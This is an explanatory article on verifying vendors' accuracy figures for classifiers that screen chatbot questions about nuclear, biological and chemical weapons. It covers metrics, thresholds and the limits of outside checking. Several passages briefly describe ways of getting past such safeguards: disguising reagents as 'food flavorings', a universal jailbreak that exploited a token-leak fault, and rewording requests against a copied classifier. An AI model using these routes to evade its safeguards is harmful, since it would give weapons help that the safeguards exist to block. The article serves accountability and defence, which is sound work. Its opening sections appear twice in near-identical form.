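# Checking vendors' accuracy claims for classifiers that screen dangerous technical questions

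## What a screening classifier does and why its accuracy is hard to check

A screening classifier is an automated system that labels a question or conversation as concerning or benign, so that an AI service can block it, reroute it or send it for review. Chatbot companies use these classifiers to keep their models from helping someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run them on live traffic and publish performance figures. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear questions, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing.

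Checking such a figure means getting the test questions, running them through the classifier and counting the mistakes. This is difficult because different parties hold the questions, the classifier and the real conversations, and each has a fairly good reason not to share what it holds. Most readers therefore rely on the word of the vendor, the company that builds or operates the classifier and publishes its figures.

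### From a question to a block

The classifier is usually a smaller language model that runs beside the chatbot and only labels text. It may read the user's question, the chatbot's answer, or a whole conversation. It gives the text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold set by the vendor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that rescores the answer at every token (a word or a piece of one) and stops the output once the score passes the threshold. Anthropic later had the classifier read answers together with the questions. Testers had got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answers hard to judge on their own.

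Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing, so vendors first screen exchanges with a classifier that needs less. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a two-stage version in which the first stage checked every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a slower, more accurate second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time, but the user never notices it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first stage in the production version is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the chatbot's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the chatbot computes while writing).

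OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar system, in which activation classifiers pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. A fast topical classifier also picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model identifies which category of threat, if any, the answer falls into. Accounts that reach a set risk level may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human.

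A flagged request is not always refused. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the service sends it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological capabilities. The user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a flag.

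### The measures, on 1,000 invented questions

Suppose a test contains 1,000 questions, 50 concerning and 950 benign. Someone, usually an expert, has given each question a reference label of concerning or benign, and every measure below is calculated as if those labels were correct. The table gives invented results for one classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Concerning questions flagged (of 50) | Benign questions flagged (of 950) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
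|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 19 | 90% | 2% | 70% | 97.6% |
| 0.2 | 49 | 95 | 98% | 10% | 34% | 90.4% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 64 of the 1,000 questions, of which 45 were concerning and 19 were benign. Recall, which vendors also call the detection rate, is the share of concerning questions that the classifier flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign questions that it flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are concerning, 45 of 64, or 70%. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it labels correctly, 45 plus 931 out of 1,000, or 97.6%.

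All three rows show the same classifier at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cuts the missed questions from five to one but raises the false alarms from 19 to 95. Raising it to 0.8 eliminates the false alarms but lets 15 concerning questions through.

Accuracy is highest in the row with the most misses. Benign questions make up 95% of this test, so a program that never flagged anything would score 95% accuracy, which makes accuracy a poor headline number for a safety device. Whoever built the test chose the 5% share of concerning questions. The share in real traffic, called the base rate, is probably far lower for weapons questions. Precision falls as the base rate falls, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

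Some vendors set their thresholds to reach a target recall, and others set them to limit false alarms. In the system card for ChatGPT Agent, published in July 2025, OpenAI reports choosing the threshold of its topical biology classifier to guarantee recall of at least 0.95. The classifier reached recall of 0.960 and precision of 0.737, so roughly one flag in four fell on something other than biology. Cunningham and colleagues instead limited false alarms by setting the deciding threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and they accepted whatever recall resulted. Comparing a recall figure from the first method with a refusal rate from the second would be of little help in judging which classifier is better.

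The two-stage design also makes accuracy harder to check because a published figure may describe only one stage. In the ChatGPT Agent system, the first stage had recall of 0.960 and the second had recall of 0.838. These figures can't properly be multiplied to conclude that the whole chain would catch about 80% of dangerous content, because OpenAI measured them on different kinds of examples. It tested the first stage on examples meant to resemble ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels, and the second on deliberately hard cases that biology experts had labelled by hand. The hard cases included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) that an earlier version had missed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports on the whole chain, which is more useful to a reader.

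Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. Widening the margin gives Anthropic more confidence that harmful requests won't get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic counts flags inside the margin as false positives, but it doesn't count flags on dual-use work that it means to block, such as virology that could serve either medicine or a weapon. A virologist developing a vaccine would consider such a flag a mistake, so the false positive rate depends on whose label is used as the reference.

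In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for the Fable 5 biology classifier, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. The company wrote that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but didn't give a recall figure with that statement. The 85% drop alone doesn't show whether the classifier became better at distinguishing dangerous questions from harmless ones, as Anthropic says, or whether its threshold was loosened.

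In an outside test, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the safeguarded GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. This resembles moving down the table above, but the threshold may not have changed, because SecureBio counted the model's own evasive answers together with outright blocks.

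### Why an outsider cannot rerun the test

To repeat a vendor's test, a checker needs the questions, their reference labels, and the classifier set to the threshold the vendor actually uses. The checker also needs a sample of real conversations to learn whether the result holds in ordinary use.

The test questions belong to an expert body or depend on its knowledge. NNSA knows which nuclear details are dangerous because it works with secrets, and secrecy law limits what it may share. It gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that separate concerning conversations from benign ones. The list was written so that Anthropic's staff could see it, but the knowledge behind it stayed with the government. Biology has a milder form of this problem even where nothing is formally secret, because a well-chosen question about making a weapon shows the reader which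 steps matter. OpenAI therefore withholds details of its biological threat scenarios from the public and shares them with a few trusted outside parties. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because a vendor could train its classifier on them.

The vendor owns the classifier and its threshold. An attacker with a copy of both could reword a request in private until it scored below the threshold, then send only that version. OpenAI therefore publishes a summary of its internal safeguards report without details that might help attackers. In its own testing, OpenAI told four private red-teaming firms (companies it asked to attack the system) which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, and found that this let them probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have.

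Anthropic went further with Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced language models, and at first didn't tell users when a classifier fired. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that "visible safeguards can be probed" and its admission that hiding them had been the wrong trade-off. The security argument for secrecy is therefore real, but it has limits that a vendor can misjudge. A vendor with a weak classifier would want to make the same argument, and an outsider can't easily tell whether secrecy is protecting a classifier from probing or hiding its weakness.

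The third secret is users' conversations. They would show how a classifier behaves in practice, but they are the material a vendor is least able to share. Privacy also affected the design of the nuclear test. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop, a news site covering US government technology, that the company had generated its test prompts instead of taking them from users (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Test questions written or generated in this way are called synthetic prompts.

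An outsider can still type questions into the public product and count the refusals, but I expect this to catch only a badly broken classifier. The outsider cannot separate the classifier's effect from that of the model's own training to refuse. Anthropic is also adding account trust signals to its safeguards, and OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers risky, so two people may get different results from the same question. A tester who sends hundreds of weapons questions will also look much like someone who wants a weapon, and OpenAI bans users for that.

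## What a screening classifier does and why its accuracy is hard to check

A screening classifier is an automated system that labels a question or conversation as concerning or benign, so that an AI service can block it, reroute it or send it for review. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to keep their models from helping someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run them on live traffic and publish performance figures. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear questions that it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing.

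Checking a figure like that involves running the test questions through the classifier and counting the mistakes. This is hard to do because different parties hold the questions, the classifier and the real conversations, and each has a fairly good reason not to share what it holds. Most readers therefore rely on the word of the vendor, the company that builds or operates the classifier and publishes its figures.

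### From a question to a block

The classifier is usually a smaller language model that runs beside the chatbot and only labels text. It may read the user's question, the chatbot's answer, or a whole conversation. It scores the text and flags it if the score is above a threshold set by the vendor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that rescores the answer at every token (a word or a piece of one) and stops the output as soon as the score passes the threshold. Anthropic later had the classifier read answers together with the questions that prompted them, because testers had got the chatbot to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made its answers hard to recognize as dangerous on their own.

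Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing power, so vendors put a lighter one in front. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a two-stage system in which the first stage read every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a slower, more accurate second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not cause a refusal. In the production version, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while writing).

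OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast topical classifier also flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model identifies which threat category, if any, the answer falls into. Accounts that reach a set risk level may undergo deeper automated review and sometimes human review.

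A flagged request is not always refused. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the service sends it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological capabilities. The user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

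### The measures, on 1,000 invented questions

Suppose a test contains 1,000 questions, 50 concerning and 950 benign. Someone, usually an expert, has decided which are which. These decisions are the reference labels, and every measure below is calculated as if they were correct. The table gives invented results for one classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Concerning questions flagged (of 50) | Benign questions flagged (of 950) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
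|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 19 | 90% | 2% | 70% | 97.6% |
| 0.2 | 49 | 95 | 98% | 10% | 34% | 90.4% |

At the threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 64 of the 1,000 questions, of which 45 are truly concerning and 19 are benign. Recall, which vendors also call the detection rate, is the share of concerning questions that the classifier flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign questions that it flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are concerning, 45 of 64, or about 70%. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it labels correctly, 45 plus 931 out of 1,000, or 97.6%.

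All three rows show the same classifier at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cuts the number of missed concerning questions from five to one but raises false alarms from 19 to 95. Raising it to 0.8 eliminates false alarms but misses 15 concerning questions.

Accuracy is highest in the row with the most misses. Because 95% of the questions in this test are benign, a program that never flagged anything would score 95% accuracy, so accuracy is a poor main measure for a safety device. Whoever built the test chose the 5% share of concerning questions. The share in real traffic, called the base rate, is probably far lower for weapons questions. A lower base rate reduces precision even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

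Vendors can set a classifier's threshold to reach a target recall or to limit false alarms. In the system card for ChatGPT Agent, published in July 2025, OpenAI reports choosing the threshold of its topical biology classifier to secure recall of at least 0.95. The classifier reached 0.960 with precision of 0.737, so roughly one flag in four fell on something other than biology. Cunningham and colleagues instead set the threshold of the deciding classifier so that it would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and that choice determined its recall. Readers can learn very little about which classifier is better by comparing a recall figure from the first method with a flag rate from the second.

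With a two-stage design, a published figure may describe only one stage. In the ChatGPT Agent system, the first stage had recall of 0.960 and the second had recall of 0.838. These figures can't really be multiplied to conclude that the whole chain would catch about 80% of dangerous content, because OpenAI measured them on different kinds of examples. It tested the first stage on examples meant to resemble ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels. It tested the second on deliberately hard cases that biology experts had labelled by hand, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) that an earlier version had missed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports on the chain end to end, which is more useful.

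Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are likely benign, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. A wider margin produces more false positives but gives more confidence that harmful requests won't get through. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It counts flags inside the margin as false positives, but not flags on dual-use work that it means to block, such as virology that could serve either medicine or a weapon. A virologist developing a vaccine would consider such a flag a false alarm, so the false positive rate depends on whose judgment is used as the reference label.

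In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for the Fable 5 biology classifier, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no figure for recall. The 85% drop alone doesn't show whether the classifier got better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones, as Anthropic says, or has a looser threshold.

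In an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the safeguarded GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These differences may not come from a change of threshold, even though they resemble moving down the table above, because SecureBio counted the model's own evasive answers together with outright blocks.

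### Why an outsider cannot rerun the test

To repeat a vendor's test, a checker needs the questions with their reference labels and the classifier set to the threshold the vendor uses. To learn whether the result holds in ordinary use, the checker also needs a sample of real conversations.

The test questions belong to an expert body or depend on its knowledge. NNSA knows which nuclear details are dangerous because it works with secrets, and secrecy law limits what it may share. It gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, the topics and technical details that separate concerning conversations from benign ones. The list was written so that Anthropic's staff could see it, while other information stayed classified. Biology has a milder form of this problem even where nothing is formally secret, because a reader can learn which steps matter from a well-chosen question about making a weapon.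 For this reason, OpenAI shares the details of its biological threat scenarios only with a few trusted outside parties. Publishing the questions would also make the test unreliable, because a vendor could train its classifier on them.

The classifier and its threshold belong to the vendor. An attacker with a copy of both could reword a request in private until its score was low enough, then send only that version. OpenAI therefore publishes a summary of its internal safeguards report that leaves out details that might help attackers. In its own testing, OpenAI told outside red-teamers (testers it had asked to attack the system) which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. It reports that this information let them probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have.

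Anthropic went further with Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced language models, and at first didn't notify users when a classifier fired. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that "visible safeguards can be probed" and its admission that hiding them had been the wrong trade-off. The security argument for secrecy is therefore real, though a vendor can take it too far. A vendor with a weak classifier would also want to make this argument, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a vendor is protecting a good classifier or hiding a weak one.

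Users' conversations would show how a classifier behaves in practice, but they are also private, which makes them the hardest material for a vendor to share. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, a company spokesperson said that Anthropic had generated the prompts for its nuclear test instead of taking them from users because of privacy. Test questions written or generated in this way are called synthetic prompts.

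An outsider can type questions into the public product and count the refusals, but this would probably catch only a badly broken classifier. The outsider can't easily separate the classifier's effect from that of the model's own training to refuse. Two people may also get different results from the same question, because Anthropic is adding account trust signals to its safeguards and OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers risky. A tester who sends hundreds of weapons questions will also look much like someone who wants a weapon, and OpenAI bans users for that behaviour.

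### Who relies on the figure

Users mostly want to know how often the classifier will interrupt legitimate work, and an average over all traffic is a poor guide for the people it affects most. Someone who asks for recipes will rarely trigger the biology classifier, but a toxicologist will trigger it constantly, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its biology classifier stops before any answer appears, and gives as one reason that biology is among the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. The help page doesn't list those rates, so customers have to trust that claim.

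A government agency worried about proliferation needs to know how many people seriously seeking help with a weapon get past the classifier. That depends on the classifier's recall against people who are trying to avoid detection. Recall on plainly worded test questions is at best an upper estimate of this figure.

Anthropic said it would share its nuclear approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, as a blueprint for other developers. A developer who follows it will train a different classifier and run it on different users, so Anthropic's score is only a rough guide to how well that classifier will work.

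Regulators may care less about how good the classifier is than about whether the vendor's public statement matches what the vendor measured. To check this, they need test records that include the classifier version and threshold used. The Fable 5 revision took several weeks, so a published figure can go out of date quickly.

### Three claims behind one percentage

A single accuracy percentage can be used to express three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the classifier labels test items correctly. A vendor can establish this with a set of questions and reference labels, and the result holds for those questions and others like them.

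A stronger claim is that the classifier works on real traffic. Real users write vaguely and change the subject, and some hide what they want. Anthropic found that its nuclear classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. Reviewers can find false alarms like these by checking the flagged conversations, but they have no reason to look at the conversations the classifier missed, so recall in real use is much harder to measure than precision.

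Screening also depends on the software around the classifier. In tests that Sharma and colleagues describe, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after it was flagged.

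The claim that matters most to the public is that the classifier makes it less likely that somebody builds a weapon. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* shows how easily a reader can infer this from an accuracy figure. The article says the classifier "spots dangerous nuclear-related prompts with 96% accuracy", but that figure is overall accuracy, which also counts harmless questions. The headline goes further and says that the attempt itself will fail.

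No test set can show whether blocking an answer prevents harm. That depends on what the person could have found elsewhere, and on how much of the difficulty of doing harm lies in materials and skill. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI concedes that its assessments of what its models could contribute to a biological weapon rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and cannot definitively predict real-world misuse.

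OpenAI's argument that imperfect recall may be good enough also rests on a hypothesis, namely that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If an attacker needs answers to ten questions, recall is 90%, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that the classifier misses all ten is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak can use it on all ten questions, so the misses are not independent. The chance of getting through is then close to the chance of finding the jailbreak, which recall on ordinary test questions does not measure.

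## How a vendor produces its accuracy figure

Anthropic has explained most of the steps behind the 96% accuracy figure for its nuclear classifier. The work began more than a year before the August 2025 announcement, and NNSA took part in much of it. However, Anthropic ran the scored test itself and left out several facts that someone checking the figure would want.

### From NNSA's tests of Claude to a score

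According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could misuse it for dangerous nuclear purposes. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) in a top secret environment before.

The secure setting matters because an expert's questions can reveal which details of a weapon are important, and the expert's verdicts on Claude's answers would reveal which answers were right. Testers can ask freely there, but Anthropic presumably learns only what NNSA chooses to share. Anthropic's account of the project doesn't describe what the testers asked or what Claude answered.

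After about a year of this testing, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators based on what its red team had learned, and shared it with Anthropic. The list was meant to avoid flagging discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier, but Anthropic doesn't explain how. A team can give a language model the list as instructions and have it judge each conversation against them. Or the team can use the list to produce many labelled examples and train a model on those, in which case the classifier's mistakes depend on the examples as well as the list. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes training, but only in one sentence.

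To test the classifier, Anthropic needed questions that would not expose NNSA's secrets or users' conversations. NNSA therefore supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of synthetic ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop), some concerning and some benign. Each prompt had an expected label, probably because whoever generates a prompt first decides which kind to produce.

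Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and shared the results with NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined its approach using NNSA's feedback and repeated the cycle "to improve precision". That phrase suggests that earlier versions wrongly flagged some benign prompts, but Anthropic gives no figures for those rounds.

### The published figures

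In what Anthropic calls preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, and every mistake was a concerning prompt labelled benign. On a test of exactly 300 prompts, it would have made about 11 mistakes.

Anthropic published these details in a longer post on a separate research blog. Its main announcement, *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, gives only the 96% figure and a link to that post. It does not mention that the classifier missed about one concerning prompt in twenty.

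Even readers who had the fuller figures could confuse the two kinds of error. Axios first reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, then corrected this to say that it had labelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. The original report made the classifier seem slightly too cautious, but all of its mistakes in the test had let concerning prompts through.

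Anthropic gives percentages but no counts in the text of its post or the caption to its results chart. "Hundreds" and "more than 300" describe the whole set, so a reader can't tell how many concerning prompts the 94.8% is based on, or how many benign prompts the zero is based on. The three percentages are consistent with each other only if roughly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning.

### What NNSA checked

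Anthropic writes that NNSA "validated that the classifier scores aligned with the expected labels". This could describe two quite different amounts of work.

NNSA's experts may have read each prompt and decided for themselves whether it was concerning before looking at the classifier's output. This check would be valuable because they could use classified knowledge that Anthropic's staff lack. They might notice, for example, that a prompt labelled benign asked about a detail that matters a great deal in a weapon. FedScoop's account gives this reading some support, since it describes the agency confirming whether the classifier's evaluations of the prompts were correct.

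NNSA may instead have received a table of scores and expected labels and confirmed that they agreed. This would catch a counting error or a classifier that performed badly, but not a wrong label. If Anthropic had labelled a dangerous prompt as benign and the classifier had done the same, the table would show the classifier's answer as correct.

On either reading, Anthropic operated the classifier and NNSA worked from the results it received. Anthropic doesn't report that NNSA ran the classifier, chose prompts that Anthropic had not seen, or confirmed that the tested version was the one Anthropic later deployed. I would therefore call NNSA's part an expert review of a vendor's test. For the test to be independent, NNSA would have had to control the prompts and collect the classifier's answers itself.

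More careful review of the same prompts would not reveal dangerous topics that are missing from them. NNSA supplied both the indicators used to build the classifier and the examples used to write the test prompts. If NNSA left a route to a weapon off the shareable list because the route was secret, the classifier would have no instruction to look for it. The test prompts would probably omit it too, because Anthropic's staff also had to be able to read them. The classifier could then score well on every topic NNSA was able to share and still miss questions about that route. Of the parties in the project, only NNSA could tell how large this gap is.

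### What Anthropic left out

The most important missing fact is whether the final score came from prompts that weren't used to revise the classifier. Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 300 prompts wrong in the first round. NNSA explains the mistakes, Anthropic revises the classifier, and it now gets 11 of the same 300 prompts wrong, raising its accuracy from 90% to about 96%. Some of the revisions will help with questions nobody has written yet, but others may work only for the wording of particular prompts in the set. The classifier's accuracy on 300 new prompts might be 96% again or only 91%.

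Developers usually deal with this by setting some test items aside until the system is finished. Anthropic describes repeated rounds of testing and refinement but doesn't mention setting any items aside. Axios reports that Anthropic used a "list of synthetic prompts to train and test" the classifier, which would be a serious flaw if the same prompts were used for both. But I wouldn't put much weight on that sentence, because it seems to merge NNSA's list of indicators with the prompts Anthropic generated later, which Anthropic describes as separate.

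Anthropic also leaves out the threshold and how it was chosen. <br>

A team that sees the scores before setting the threshold can get zero false positives by placing it just above the highest-scoring benign prompt, and then report whatever recall is left. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it did this, but the published figures would look the same if it had. Anthropic also does not say that it uses the test threshold on live conversations.

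The difficulty of the prompts is only partly clear. Anthropic describes its synthetic data as "clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges", which suggests few borderline cases and perhaps few disguised prompts. It doesn't report how many prompts, if any, used a jailbreak or hid a weapons question inside a legitimate one.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the prompts, but it doesn't explain all of these gaps. Anthropic could give the number of concerning and benign prompts, and say whether the last round used new ones, without revealing anything about weapons. Even the threshold would be of little use to an attacker without a copy of the classifier to score questions with.

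### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier is needed. A short notice from the institute reports her view that Anthropic's promise is "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal them and the classifier is unnecessary.

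Anthropic's general case for the classifier, given in its post, is that models are becoming more capable, that someone needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge, and that a private company can't judge this alone when the information is so sensitive. This is an argument for preparing early, but it doesn't establish that Claude could already help with a weapon.

The main disagreement is over whether a model trained only on public material can be dangerous. Khlaaf's argument depends on the dangerous information being secret, but a capable model might combine public facts into something that no single document contains. *Research Update* (2026), from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports a similar concern among experts that AI could piece together public data to find weak points in a nuclear plant's security. The experts considered this a theoretical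 possibility, and they were discussing theft and sabotage, not weapon design. The findings from NNSA's year of red-teaming would be the most direct evidence, but Anthropic's post doesn't include them.

The same update also lends some support to Khlaaf's scepticism, for a different reason. The Frontier Model Forum writes that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. It suggests that testing and strengthening the security of facilities and materials may deserve more attention than the capabilities of AI models. If that is right, a classifier could catch almost every weapons question and still reduce the danger only slightly.

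Her objection is weaker when the classifier is used to monitor traffic for misuse, as Anthropic has done with a percentage of Claude traffic. Someone who persistently asks how to build a weapon may be worth investigating even if Claude's answers are useless, just as a failed attempt to buy restricted material would be. For this purpose the classifier has to recognise what the user is trying to do, whether or not Claude knows any secrets.

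Khlaaf's argument concerns how much harm a missed question could do. It doesn't affect whether the 94.8% is correct, because the test would have produced the same score however much Claude knew about weapons. Someone who accepts the argument should care less about the missed 5.2%.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published several figures that look comparable, but each percentage depends greatly on the test behind it. The figures from 2025 describe older systems and are useful here mainly as examples of reporting. OpenAI's April system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) reports how often each model avoided producing unsafe content. These results measure the models' own refusals, not a separate classifier, but OpenAI ran both a standard test and a deliberately harder one. On requests for threatening hate speech, o3 scored 1.00 on the standard set and 0.82 on the harder set.

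The figures for screening classifiers come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), and the most recent row comes from SecureBio's 2026 outside test of GPT-6 Astra.

| System | Reported figure | Denominator | Test material and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | 94.8% flagged | Concerning prompts, number not given | Synthetic prompts built from NNSA's examples, with NNSA reviewing the results |
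| o4-mini, extremist propaganda | 93% without unsafe content | 30 prompts | OpenAI's standard refusal test, scored by an automated grader |
| ChatGPT Agent, first stage | 96.0% flagged | Content about biology | Examples meant to resemble ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels |
| ChatGPT Agent, second stage | 83.8% flagged | Dangerous biological content | Deliberately hard cases, labelled by biology experts |
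| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 82.9% refused | Requests the system should refuse | SecureBio's test, counting evasive answers together with blocks |

Anthropic's nuclear classifier scores well above the second stage of ChatGPT Agent in the second column, but OpenAI filled its test with hard cases, while Anthropic describes its own prompts as clear examples. The published figures don't show how Anthropic's classifier would do on a test as hard as OpenAI's. It might score far below 94.8%. It might also do well, since nuclear weapons questions could be easier to recognise than questions about dangerous biology, where harmful and legitimate work overlap more.

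The 82.9% figure for GPT-6 Astra covers the model and its classifiers together. A classifier's own recall could be lower if the model refused many requests by itself, or higher if the classifier flagged requests but another part of the system failed to stop the answer.

The o4-mini row is the only one with an exact count. OpenAI added a note that this category had only 30 prompts and that the model correctly refused 28, so two failures account for the whole difference between 93% and a perfect score. OpenAI gave no counts for the other categories in the same table.

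OpenAI also describes an expert check that resembles NNSA's. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, wrote the questions and detailed marking rules for a test of long answers about biological threats. An AI model graded the answers. OpenAI checked the grader's agreement with a biosecurity expert, then revised the rules and the grader in response to the expert's comments. Whether the final prompts were new matters more in the nuclear project, because NNSA was checking the classifier whose score Anthropic later published, while OpenAI's expert was checking the grader.

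### Whether anyone has repeated the nuclear test

The closest thing to a replication would be for a second company to build its own classifier from NNSA's indicators and test it on its own prompts. A similar score would suggest that the method works outside Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, and Anthropic offered its resources to developers who wanted to try.

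As of October 2026, no later results for the classifier are known from NNSA, the Frontier Model Forum or another developer. The Forum's January 2026 update links to Anthropic's post in a passage on possible safeguards but reports no test of the classifier. In 2025 the Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and concentrated instead on the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities, partly because experts had warned that progress on weapons questions would require highly classified information.

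The Forum is less optimistic than Anthropic's spokesperson about how easily companies can do this work. It writes that without realistic, detailed threat information, AI developers will find it hard to design effective tests or set meaningful thresholds. A company that worked directly with NNSA, as Anthropic proposes, might avoid part of this problem. The Forum says its future work may cover shared evaluation methods that need no classified information.

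The lack of published results is weak evidence that nobody has tried. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum releases material on this subject only after careful review by experts, because publishing it could create hazards. A member company may have tested its own nuclear classifier and shared the score only with other members.

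## What a reported percentage implies

Anthropic reported recall of 94.8%, no false positives, and 96.2% of labels correct on the nuclear test. No outsider has published a repeat of the test, but a reader can derive most of the missing counts from these three figures, then use standard formulas to calculate a margin of error for each figure. Estimating the number of false alarms in real use also requires the base rate, which Anthropic hasn't published, so the reader has to assume one.

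### The mix of test prompts

Call the concerning share of the test prompts p. The classifier got every benign prompt right, so all its mistakes fell on concerning prompts, and it missed 5.2% of those. Its error rate over the whole test was therefore 5.2% of p. An accuracy of 96.2% means an error rate of 3.8%, which gives

0.052 × p = 0.038, so p = 0.73.

By this arithmetic, about 73% of the prompts were concerning. Because Anthropic rounded its percentages, the true share could be from about 71% to 75%.

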